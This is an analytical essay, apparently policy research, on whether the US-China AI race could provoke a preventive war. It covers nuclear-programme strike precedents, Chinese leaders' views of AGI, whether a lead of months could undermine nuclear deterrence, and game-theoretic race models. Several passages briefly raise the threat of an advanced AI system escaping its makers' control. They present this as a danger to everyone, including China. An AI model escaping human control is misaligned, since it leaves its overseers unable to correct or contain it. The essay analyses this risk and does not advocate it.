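Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war low in absolute terms, but find that preventive attack is most likely if leaders *believe* that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. The abstract of the RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also concludes that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One plausible reason is that a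 state with AGI knows the technology works and may have new weapons to attack with, while a state that is behind has to guess how much AGI is worth and would be attacking a stronger opponent.

An exercise for American policy specialists offers modest support for the finding about beliefs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage favoured a more aggressive US response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. But the participants didn't bear the consequences of their advice, and real leaders might be more cautious.

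Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. But telling them nothing in advance seems worse, because they may then first confront the possibility during a crisis, when they have days to think about it instead of years.

Others who start from Fearon's theory are less reassured. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Proponents of MAIM also expect rivals to attack a state that bids for dominance. Much of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. A system that could leave every rival helpless would produce the largest shift in power the theory allows. If leaders were sure such a system was coming, Burdette and Demelash's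 estimate would be much too low.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

No state is known to have attacked another's AI programme to stop the balance of power from shifting. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, though no attack took place in the case most like the present rivalry.

President Kennedy was worried enough about a Chinese bomb to seek Soviet help in preventing it. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, then argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power in Asia less than many officials feared. Bombing would also delay the Chinese programme by only a few years, and the United States could not be sure it had found every site. In September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Lyndon Johnson's senior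 advisers decided that they would rather let the test happen than launch an unprovoked attack.

This fits the theory, because American officials came to expect a smaller shift and doubted that an attack would work, while the risk of a wider war remained. But the advisers added that they would look closely at striking the nuclear sites if the two countries were already fighting over something else. Mueller warns that data centres could become targets in the same way during a war over Taiwan.

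Israel risked much less in 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, was busy fighting Iran, and had concentrated the most worrying part of its programme in one visible building. After the raid, Iraq built a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one.

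The attacks on Iran in June 2025 were much larger. Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists. American bombers and a submarine then struck three sites, including the enrichment plant at Fordow, deep inside a mountain. Israel had already weakened Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, which made the attack less risky than it would have been a few years earlier. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within two days of the American raid.

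American estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years, and inspectors could no longer account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. The strikes did not settle the dispute either. In March 2026, during renewed conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The war had other causes, but the attacks show that a government will treat commercial data centres as targets.

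In 2010 Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps published a statistical study of cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. A state was more likely to do so if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policies diverged, and if the target was highly autocratic.

The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their foreign policies diverge on many questions. Both factors would make an attack by either country more likely, while China's autocracy would make the United States more likely to attack China than the reverse. But the dataset leaves out nuclear-armed targets, so it can't show how either country would treat a rival that could destroy its cities. The closest case is from 1969, after border clashes between the Soviet Union and China, which had by then tested nuclear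 weapons. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack.

Governments can also fight to prevent a shift that isn't coming. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US leaders promised to take opportunities to strike potential adversaries first, according to a RAND study for the US Air Force. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely because of weapons programmes that turned out to no longer exist. A similar mistake about AI would be easy to make. Spies can photograph a reactor or count centrifuges, but the evidence that a laboratory was close to AGI would consist largely of private test results and its staff's opinions.

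### China fearing eclipse, America fearing to be overtaken

Either country could be the declining state in the model. China would be that state if American AI began to improve itself and the American lead of six to nine months became too large to close. The United States would be if China matched American models and then used its own factories, electricity and robots to pull ahead.

China has a strong reason to wait while it expects to stay close behind the United States. If it expects to copy each American advance within a year, it is like the state in the second row of the table, whose chances barely fall if it waits. It would move to the first row if it came to believe that the next American model would make copying useless. China would probably try theft and sabotage before attacking openly, because stealing a model could narrow the American lead, while destroying a data centre would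 only slow the lead's growth.

Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies describes the American case. If the United States reached AGI first with a lead as narrow as it had in late 2026, its monopoly might last less than a year. Officials who thought a monopoly was worth fighting for would have to decide within that period whether to attack. They would have other options, such as tighter chip controls and better security at the laboratories, which the theory suggests they would prefer. An attack on China, unlike those on Iraq and Iran, would also risk nuclear retaliation.

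Washington think tanks now discuss the military option openly. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) recommends that the US government rehearse when and how it would act to keep China from getting AGI. It also raises the possibility of strikes on Chinese data centres in an extreme case, even before China has AGI, and says that planners would have to consider the risk of general war. An AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), misrepresented this as a proposal to attack. Officials in Beijing could read that entry and miss the paper's qualifications.

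CNAS also warns that there might be no clear moment when AGI arrives, which affects when a state might attack. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke preventive action when they cross an important military threshold, and the clearest example is getting nuclear weapons. A nuclear test is hard to mistake, but AI improves in many steps, each of which may look too small to justify a war. This gradual progress probably restrains states, although a frightened government might pick its own threshold, such as a laboratory's announcement that it had automated its research.

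Levy adds that states with preventive motives sometimes try to provoke their rival into starting the war, so that the rival takes the blame. In 1914 German leaders wanted to block Russia's rise but insisted that Russia mobilise first. A preventive war over AI might therefore begin with a confrontation about something else.

### How Chinese leaders see AGI

If beliefs matter most, the risk of a Chinese preventive attack depends on whether Xi Jinping and his colleagues think AGI is near and decisive. Public evidence suggests they regard AI as vital but gives little sign that they expect a sudden and permanent American victory.

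Xi's statements leave unclear how decisive he expects AI to be. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, according to Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. In January 2026 he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation", as Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) reports. But he mentioned quantum computing and biotechnology alongside it, which suggests he may not expect AI to settle the balance of power by itself.

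The language adds to the difficulty, because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a category that includes today's chatbots. The Politburo used the term in spring 2023, and readers still disagree about what it meant. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a sceptic and a believer, the believer takes the phrase as a sign of serious long-term ambition. The sceptic doubts this, partly because Beijing put only $300 million into an earlier, much-advertised AI "megaproject", which ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

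Chinese plans focus more on using AI than on reaching AGI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to the commentary in *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. The five-year plan published in March 2026 devotes less than half a sentence of its 140 pages to AGI, according to one participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*. *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), from Kyle Chan's newsletter High Capacity, finds that Chinese technology executives talk openly about AGI but policymakers don't seem focused on a race to it. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a two-sided race misleading.

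The Jamestown Foundation disagrees, arguing that AGI has moved from an implicit aim to an explicit policy goal and that Beijing sees frontier research and wide adoption as supporting each other. Local governments began AGI pilot schemes in 2020, and by April 2025 Shanghai had an official classification of AGI's subfields. This is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state want AGI, but weaker evidence that the top leaders expect it soon, since local governments often adopt whatever vocabulary the central government favours. CNAS itself takes a position between the two views, concluding that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides Silicon Valley.

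Some Chinese researchers also expect AGI to come by a different route. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a system that would improve by acting in the physical world through a robot body. Leaders who shared this view might expect progress to depend on robots and factories, where China is strong, and be less afraid of an American model that writes its own code. They could also be unprepared if the American approach worked.

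Fear of losing control of AI could be a motive separate from fear of American power. A Chinese government that thought an American system might escape its makers' control would want to stop it even if Washington's intentions were friendly. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that Xi mentioned the "loss of control" of AI in a speech to the World AI Conference, his first known reference to that danger. It adds that it is unclear whether China's leaders worry about the same failures as Western safety researchers.

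All of this evidence comes from public sources, and the most important discussions may be secret. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found little sign of a top-down Chinese AGI effort in 2025, acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector. The Chinese army's newspaper, PLA Daily, has since carried an article on how AGI would change war. Fearon's point about bluffing also applies, since a country that feared a preventive attack on its AGI programme would have good reason to appear uninterested in AGI. American companies have an incentive to portray China as racing for AGI, because this helps them argue for government support and against regulation.

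The beliefs that would make a Chinese preventive attack likely do not seem to have been widespread in Beijing in late 2026. They are more common in Washington and Silicon Valley, which is another reason to take the risk of an American preventive attack at least as seriously as the risk of a Chinese one. But official views can change quickly. The Politburo first mentioned AGI within about six months of ChatGPT's release.

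## Could a small AI lead overcome nuclear deterrence?

An AI lead would be most worth fighting over if it could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one state could impose its will even on a nuclear power. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who write on AI and nuclear strategy, told Rodriguez in an interview that AI could give a state that advantage if it undermined nuclear deterrence. If deterrence held, a state with far better AI would still face a rival that could destroy its cities.

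The argument that a lead of months could be enough has five steps:

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research.
2. AI progress becomes much faster as a result.
3. The leader pulls away, because it automated its research first.
4. The wider gap gives the leader weapons or defences that cancel its rival's nuclear forces.
5. The leader builds and deploys them before the rival can respond.

All five steps have to hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 33 percent chance of being true. At 50 percent each, it would have a 3 percent chance. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how moderate disagreement about each step can lead to large disagreement about the conclusion.

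### Automated AI research

AI does a growing share of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The share was under 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI either leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work. Claude has not reached AL5 in any area.

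These figures come from a single company, Anthropic, which measured itself using Slack messages and other internal records. Its chief executive had called for slower AI development a few days earlier, and a steep rise both supports his case and advertises the company's product.

The share of the work AI does is also different from the gain in speed. Suppose Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before. A 100-day project would then take 74 days, making research about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly, the project would take ten days. Most of the gain therefore comes late, when little is left for people to do. The real gain today could be lower than 1.35, because people have to check the AI's work and experiments still have to wait for chips. It could be higher if AI also speeds up the tasks that people lead.

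There is no clear public evidence yet that this has accelerated progress. Anthropic itself says only that AI's growing role *could* accelerate it. If research had become several times faster, scores on Epoch AI's index should be climbing faster too, but Epoch describes the frontier's rise with a single rate of 14 points a year. However, Claude led almost none of the work as recently as February, so the effect may be too new to show up in released models.

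The evidence is just as thin for science in general. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, finds very few measurements of AI's effect on scientific progress. Some experts it cites expect centuries of progress in a few decades. Others warn that AI could slow science by helping researchers get good predictions from wrong theories.

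### From faster research to a wider gap

If automation made research ten times as fast, an American head start of seven months would amount to almost six years of progress at the old pace. But if China then automated its research and followed the same path at the same speed, it would still reach each American advance seven months later. The United States would have those seven months to turn any advance into a military advantage that China couldn't match. The delay would be longer if China's shortage of compute slowed its automated research.

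In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy weighs whether Beijing would expect to lose its power, or its place among the great powers, if only the United States had superintelligence. One reason it might is that chips and algorithms can still improve a great deal, so a small head start in automated research could grow into a large one. Another is that an American system that escaped human control would endanger China along with everyone else. Chinese intelligence would probably notice the danger in advance, since American laboratories are not secure enough to keep it out and the acceleration in research would probably last months or years.

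Nuclear weapons would be hard for even an early superintelligence to neutralise, and Delaney thinks an attempt could leave dozens of warheads usable. China might also keep the gap small by copying American work. It could misread the situation, because many influential people in China doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence, and a spy can report what a laboratory has built without knowing how it will affect the balance of power.

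Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that Chinese leaders would expect China to lose its power if nobody else had anything close to the American system. This doesn't imply a 70 percent chance that they would be right, or that they would believe the same of a rival seven months ahead.

Delaney also distinguishes an advantage that makes victory nearly certain from an "overwhelming strategic advantage", which allows victory with almost no losses. The difference matters for deterrence because a United States that was sure to defeat China but would lose Los Angeles in the process might well decide not to try.

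### Why a disarming strike is so hard

James Fearon's chapter for Kreps and colleagues is the most detailed argument that AI will not give any state this kind of advantage over a nuclear power. Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy them even while losing on the battlefield. Fearon argues that AI could change that only by enabling either a first strike that destroys practically all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that remain.

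A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. AI might greatly improve the searching and planning. But the attack would still depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people all working as intended, and replacing the people with machines would add hardware that could fail.

The attacker also couldn't test the whole strike beforehand. Engineers can improve an air traffic system because it runs every day and they can study its failures, but a disarming strike would happen only once, against an enemy trying to fool the attacker. Simulations would help, but they rest on assumptions that no one can check against real data. Fearon therefore doubts that an AI system could reliably estimate its plan's chance of success, even if the plan would work.

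A supporter of the first-strike argument could reply that armed forces can test each part of a strike. American crews can practise tracking real Chinese submarines, for example. Such tests would give a president some confidence in each part, but much less that they would all work together at the same time.

Destroying every Chinese missile able to reach the United States would be difficult even if each attack were very reliable. Suppose China had 300 such missiles and each had a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying all 300 would be only 5 percent. With a 99.9 percent success rate, that chance would be 74 percent. Independence is also a generous assumption, because if American analysts had misidentified one type of decoy, many attacks would fail together, and the analysts might discover the mistake only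 when Chinese missiles were in the air.

The defender can make a disarming strike harder at modest cost. Decoys complicate sensor fusion, which means combining data from many sensors into one reliable picture. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, argues that no computer may be able to do this well enough for a disarming strike. A state worried about its submarines could keep some in a large inland lake, such as Lake Qinghai in China, where enemy hunters could not reach them. It could also place weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits. Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, seems to have been partly a response to American missile defence.

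A cyberattack might disable the network that carries a rival's launch orders, but the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons before the network recovered. The defender can also cut its launch systems off from outside networks and use codes printed on paper. Fearon admits that these precautions would not help if AI could brainwash the officers in charge, but he adds that the world might then have several bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

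### Why a perfect defence is harder still

Fearon thinks missile defence faces even worse obstacles. The attacker can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. In July 2021 China tested a weapon that flew around the world and released a manoeuvring glider, which came close to its target. If missile defences became nearly perfect, states could still deliver nuclear weapons by other means, such as underwater drones or smuggling. Fearon points out that governments have failed to keep out large quantities of drugs.

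An imperfect defence could still help if combined with a first strike. In the example above, where the strike has a 99 percent success rate against each missile, interceptors that stopped 90 percent of the surviving missiles would raise the chance of none getting through from 5 to 74 percent. The United States would still have a one in four chance of losing at least one city, assuming each missile that got through hit one.

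Fearon's argument is compatible with large military effects short of conquest. If either country could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the other's, it could gain a great advantage in a conventional war, such as one over Taiwan, at least for a time. If both were good at breaking into the other's networks, this might slightly reduce the risk of war, since neither could trust its own systems enough to begin a complicated operation.

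He also accepts that AI could weaken a nuclear force that stayed the same. The country that owns it would then have to improve it, and the resulting arms race would bring its own dangers.

### Could AI make the countermeasures unaffordable?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disputes the assumption that a state will always be able to counter a disarming strike cheaply. He agrees that such a strike has been out of reach, but attributes this to cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the spending contest. If AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the side building interceptors would win. The country leading in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in space and enough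 satellites to watch the oceans and roads continuously.

That example depends on the price of an interceptor falling a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware by the mid-2030s, which would still leave the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

Even a tenfold fall in costs is ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, direct production costs are 31 to 51 percent of spending, and research and overheads make up the rest. If AI did all the research and office work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to eliminate most production costs. Pimpale thinks much of that is possible, because production includes engineering work and the price of parts reflects design and testing more than materials. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation,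 can cost over $100,000 though its components may cost only a few thousand.

Pimpale's argument also requires a large lead. It gives good reason to doubt that deterrence would survive an AI gap of ten years, but only weak reason to think that a gap of months could end it. With a lead of seven months, Chinese engineers would get the same savings seven months after the Americans, and Chinese missiles would become cheaper too. The United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation until 2028, and a project of this size takes years to complete. In that time, a close follower could expand its arsenal or build its own version.

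### China's missiles and submarines

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, the Federation of American Scientists' annual estimate, estimates that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in mid-2026 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The United States had 5,177 in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). China has 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States. More than 300 of these launchers may have missiles assigned, with over 400 warheads in total. The Pentagon expects China's arsenal to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

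Submarines are the usual example of a deterrent that AI might expose. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers can find a stationary one if the sky is clear. Neither method can track a submarine reliably, so Pimpale would add large numbers of underwater drones. Pruet and colleagues point to superconducting magnetic sensors, which AI might help improve, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

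A Chinese advance in submarine detection would worry Washington more than an American one should worry Beijing, because the American deterrent relies much more on submarines staying hidden. China has only six missile submarines, and by one estimate the early ones are about a hundred times louder than the quietest American and Russian boats. They can't hit the continental United States from the South China Sea. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six at a naval base or shipyard. American and allied forces already try to track those that go to sea.

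Mobile missiles matter more to China. Radar satellites used to search for submarines could also search for launchers on the road, and a launcher is easy to destroy once an attacker knows where it is. But China can keep its launchers in tunnels spread across large mountain ranges. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that no adversary, however large its arsenal, could prevent China from retaliating with at least some of these missiles.

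China has also built about 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three northern deserts. Their locations are known, but destroying a silo takes a nearly direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon says that more than 100 of the silos contain missiles, but Kristensen and colleagues haven't seen widespread loading in commercial satellite images. An attacker who couldn't tell which silos were full would have to use weapons on all of them, including the empty ones.

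A surprise attack on China's nuclear force would be easiest in peacetime, because China seems to store nearly all its warheads apart from the missiles. American intelligence has also reported silo lids that didn't open properly. Kristensen and colleagues think an attack would more likely follow a period of tension, which would give China time to mount the warheads. But China might not feel safe leaving them off in peacetime if it thought American AI had made a surprise attack more practical.

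### Many small advances or one large one

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that one state will ever be able to suddenly disarm another. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. He argues that cause and effect in biology and strategy are too tangled for more intelligence to produce a proportional gain. Where AI does help, scientists still have to check its discoveries and factories have to make the products, which can take years.

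Pruet and colleagues give a reason to expect less uneven progress. So far, new models have tended to improve in mathematics, coding and writing together, so the laboratory that first reaches one important level of ability may be first to reach many. This argument is reasonable for work done on a computer, but finding a submarine also depends on the physics of seawater and on having sensors in the right place, so progress there could lag far behind progress in coding.

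Uneven AI progress can also weaken nuclear deterrence. An AI system that was extraordinary at breaking into networks but ordinary at everything else would threaten China's command systems without the general rise in American power that might warn Beijing. Small advances can also come quickly. If automated research produced a thousand of them in a few months, the Chinese government would have little time to respond to any one.

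Much therefore depends on how fast a scientific lead turns into working equipment. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class American submarines had made its first deployment. This is an illustration rather than a forecast. Such progress would seriously threaten a fleet designed to serve for decades, but the threat would take ten years to develop. For a lead of months to be decisive, the leader would have to design, build and deploy its new systems within those months, and keep the rival from noticing or adding a few hundred decoys.

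### When a government fears for its deterrent

A disarming strike seems very unlikely to become possible while an AI lead remains narrow, but a government might still come to fear one. According to a RAND study described in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), the main nuclear danger of AI is its potential to encourage people to take apocalyptic risks.

Fearon's point about testing applies differently to the two sides. An American president who can't test a first strike has a strong reason not to order one. Chinese leaders can't test it either, and they can't see how confident the president is, so they would have to trust that the Americans understood the limits of their own system. That trust might be hard to keep if an American laboratory announced that it had fully automated AI research and officials in Washington talked about permanent superiority.

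If China feared that American AI could find its missiles, it would be unlikely to launch them first, since the United States could retaliate many times over. Even if the AI could not actually find them, China would more probably move launchers out of their bases, put warheads on missiles and prepare to fire as soon as it detected an attack. Each step would make the force harder to destroy. American officers watching by satellite could mistake the same steps for preparations for a Chinese strike, and they would have to decide how to respond with little time and poor information.

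China has been preparing for such a situation. By early 2025 it probably had five early-warning satellites, and the Pentagon believes it intends to be able to launch its missiles before incoming warheads land. In an exercise in November 2021, a missile unit learned that a simulated enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. It isn't known whether the unit's missiles were nuclear, and Kristensen and colleagues caution that such training doesn't prove a more aggressive policy. The United States and Russia keep similar options.

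Interference with nuclear forces could make nuclear use more likely even without a physical attack. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but some Chinese officials have said privately that the promise might not hold if conventional weapons hit the country's nuclear forces. The Pentagon thinks Beijing might also consider nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack that threatened its command system. Pimpale doubts that anyone could take over an early-warning system outright, but thinks attackers could use flaws discovered by AI to confuse or delay it. Chinese officers might mistake an intrusion meant only to gather information for the start of a disarming strike.

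Neither government seemed to be thinking in these terms when Mazarr wrote. He concedes, though, that perceptions matter at least as much as reality and that crossing a single dramatic threshold could change them.

China's nuclear build-up may reduce the danger. Kristensen and colleagues suggest leaders with a larger and more capable arsenal might worry less about losing it and be less likely to overreact. But the new silo fields may be years from full operation, and an American claim to have automated AI research could come before then.

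## Is a narrow lead more dangerous than a wide one?

A lead of months is unlikely to let the United States disarm China. It could still be more dangerous than a lead of years if it led both sides to cut corners on safety, or left each thinking it could win a war. Political scientists disagreed about whether near-equality between great powers makes war more or less likely long before AI mattered.

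### Two theories of power and war

According to power-transition theory, war is most likely when two great powers are nearly equal. A. F. K. Organski, who proposed the theory in 1958, argued that the strongest state shapes the international order to suit itself. A weaker state that dislikes this order must accept it, because it would lose a war. It becomes dangerous once it has a real chance of winning. Organski and Jacek Kugler later found that major wars among the strongest powers came when one was overtaking another, although about half the time, one overtook another without war.

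According to balance-of-power theory, near-equality restrains both sides because neither can count on winning. A state that grows much stronger than the others can bully or attack them, so they arm and form alliances against it. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known modern proponent of this view, thought the Cold War was fairly stable because it had two superpowers of comparable strength.

Applied to AI, power-transition theory suggests that the United States should widen its lead, because the greatest danger would come as China caught up. Balance-of-power theory suggests that a narrow lead is safer, and that China would arm faster if American AI moved further ahead.

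Neither theory was designed for a lead in one technology. Organski compared countries' total resources. China's economy is already about 28 percent larger than America's after adjusting for price differences, according to *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, a 2026 commentary from African Futures and Innovation. So China could be a near-equal challenger in Organski's sense while trailing badly in AI. In both theories, an AI lead matters only to the extent that it changes who would win a war.

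Powell (1996) found that the risk of war is lowest when what each state already has matches what it could get by fighting, whether or not the two are equally strong, so equality may not be the right thing to look at either. On that view, AI becomes dangerous when it changes what force could achieve and the two governments don't adjust their demands. For instance, if AI made Taiwan much easier to invade, China might stop accepting an arrangement it had tolerated for decades.

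### How a close race erodes caution

A narrow lead also affects how carefully the leader builds its AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can go faster by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

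Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a team values a rival's success depends on "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the team values the rival's success as much as its own, and at 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, enmity is 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing just under 0.3. Its AI would then have almost a 30 percent chance of success, while losing would gain it nothing. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2, where the follower can't win even by dropping all precautions. The chance of disaster is then 80 percent.

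In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 1, a lead of 0.6 would reduce the chance of disaster to 40 percent, as would a lead of 0.3 if enmity were 0.5.

These figures can't be converted into months. A lead of 1 in the model equals the most a team could gain by abandoning every precaution, and nobody knows how much time that would save a real laboratory. A six-month lead would be wide if precautions delay a new AI system by one month, but narrow if they delay it by a year. The model also leaves out military force, so the follower has no option to attack the leader.

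Some advocates of racing treat a lead as a safety margin. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes and criticises this argument.

A leader six months ahead that paused to study a troubling model would be level with its rival after six months. If the problem took a year to solve, the leader would have to choose between falling behind and continuing with an unsafe system. With an 18-month lead, it could take the full year and still be six months ahead.

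A follower that relies on the leader's work would probably slow down once it caught up, so the United States might lose its lead during a nine-month pause without falling far behind. But the leader can't be sure how large its lead is. A cautious government that thought it was six months ahead, but might be only three months ahead, would plan to pause for only three months.

A single company also cannot use the country's whole lead to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably closer to each other than to any Chinese laboratory, so if either paused, it would fall behind the other long before China caught up. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors usually mean more danger. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and 1. If teams know one another's capabilities and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Halving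 the enmity between two teams lowers it to 42 percent.

### When racing is the rational choice

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND examine when a government would choose to race. In their model, two countries each choose either a steady pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Both countries lose c if either accelerates, because the resulting AI is more dangerous to everyone.

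Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the other country does, if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left-hand side is how much accelerating raises a country's chance of being first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second.

In an example with invented numbers, first place is worth 100 and second place is worth 40. When its rival accelerates, a country has a 30 percent chance of winning if it keeps a steady pace and a 50 percent chance if it accelerates too. Accelerating therefore raises its expected payoff by 0.2 × 60, or 12, before subtracting the downsides of accelerating.

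| What the two countries do | Payoffs if the shared cost is 5 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep a steady pace | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one accelerates | 77 for it, 53 for the other | 62 for it, 38 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each |

If accelerating lowers a country's payoff by 5, each country still does better by accelerating, whatever it expects the other to do. Both accelerate and end up with 65 instead of the 70 they would get if both went slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to go slowly would not last, because each side would gain by breaking it.

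With a cost of 20, a country that trusts its rival to keep a steady pace has no reason to accelerate, since it would get 62 instead of 70. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, since it would get 50 instead of 38. Checks that let each side see the other's pace could therefore be enough to prevent a race.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence creates this second kind of situation, which they call a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about their survival. Katzke and Futerman reply that, under those assumptions, a race would greatly increase the risk of great-power war, losing control of the AI, and undermining liberal democracy. Both sides would then face enough harm to make cooperation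 the better choice for each.

That is a good reply to someone who thinks superintelligence is all-powerful and racing is safe. It is less persuasive against someone who expects a large but limited advantage and a low risk of disaster, because that view is closer to the first column of the table. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the winner could completely dominate the loser. If it could not, coming first rather than second is worth less than racers suppose. In the example, raising the value of second place from 40 to 80 reduces the gain from accelerating to 4, so racing would no longer be the better choice even at a cost of 5.

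RAND's result depends on the assumption that a single reckless country causes all the damage. Once one country accelerates, the other can't make things any worse, so it may as well join in even if the cost is 1,000. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model, but its players also race however large the catastrophe might be. In RAND's model, though, if each country that accelerated added its own 20 to the cost, a steady pace would be better whatever the rival did. A country facing a racing rival would get 38 by holding back and only 30 by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result could change in this way. Their assumption fits the escape of a dangerous AI, which one laboratory could cause alone, but it fits a military crisis less well, because a crisis is more likely when both governments are hurrying than when only one is.

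The two countries in the RAND model are equals, so it doesn't directly compare narrow and wide leads, but the same reasoning extends to them. If one country were so far ahead that accelerating raised its chance of winning only from 95 to 97 percent, it would gain 1.2, which is less than either cost in the table. The follower would gain little from accelerating too. A wide lead might make losing worse, since the loser would wait longer to benefit from AGI. But first place would have to be worth at least 250 more than second, instead of 60, for a gain of two percentage points to justify a cost of 5.

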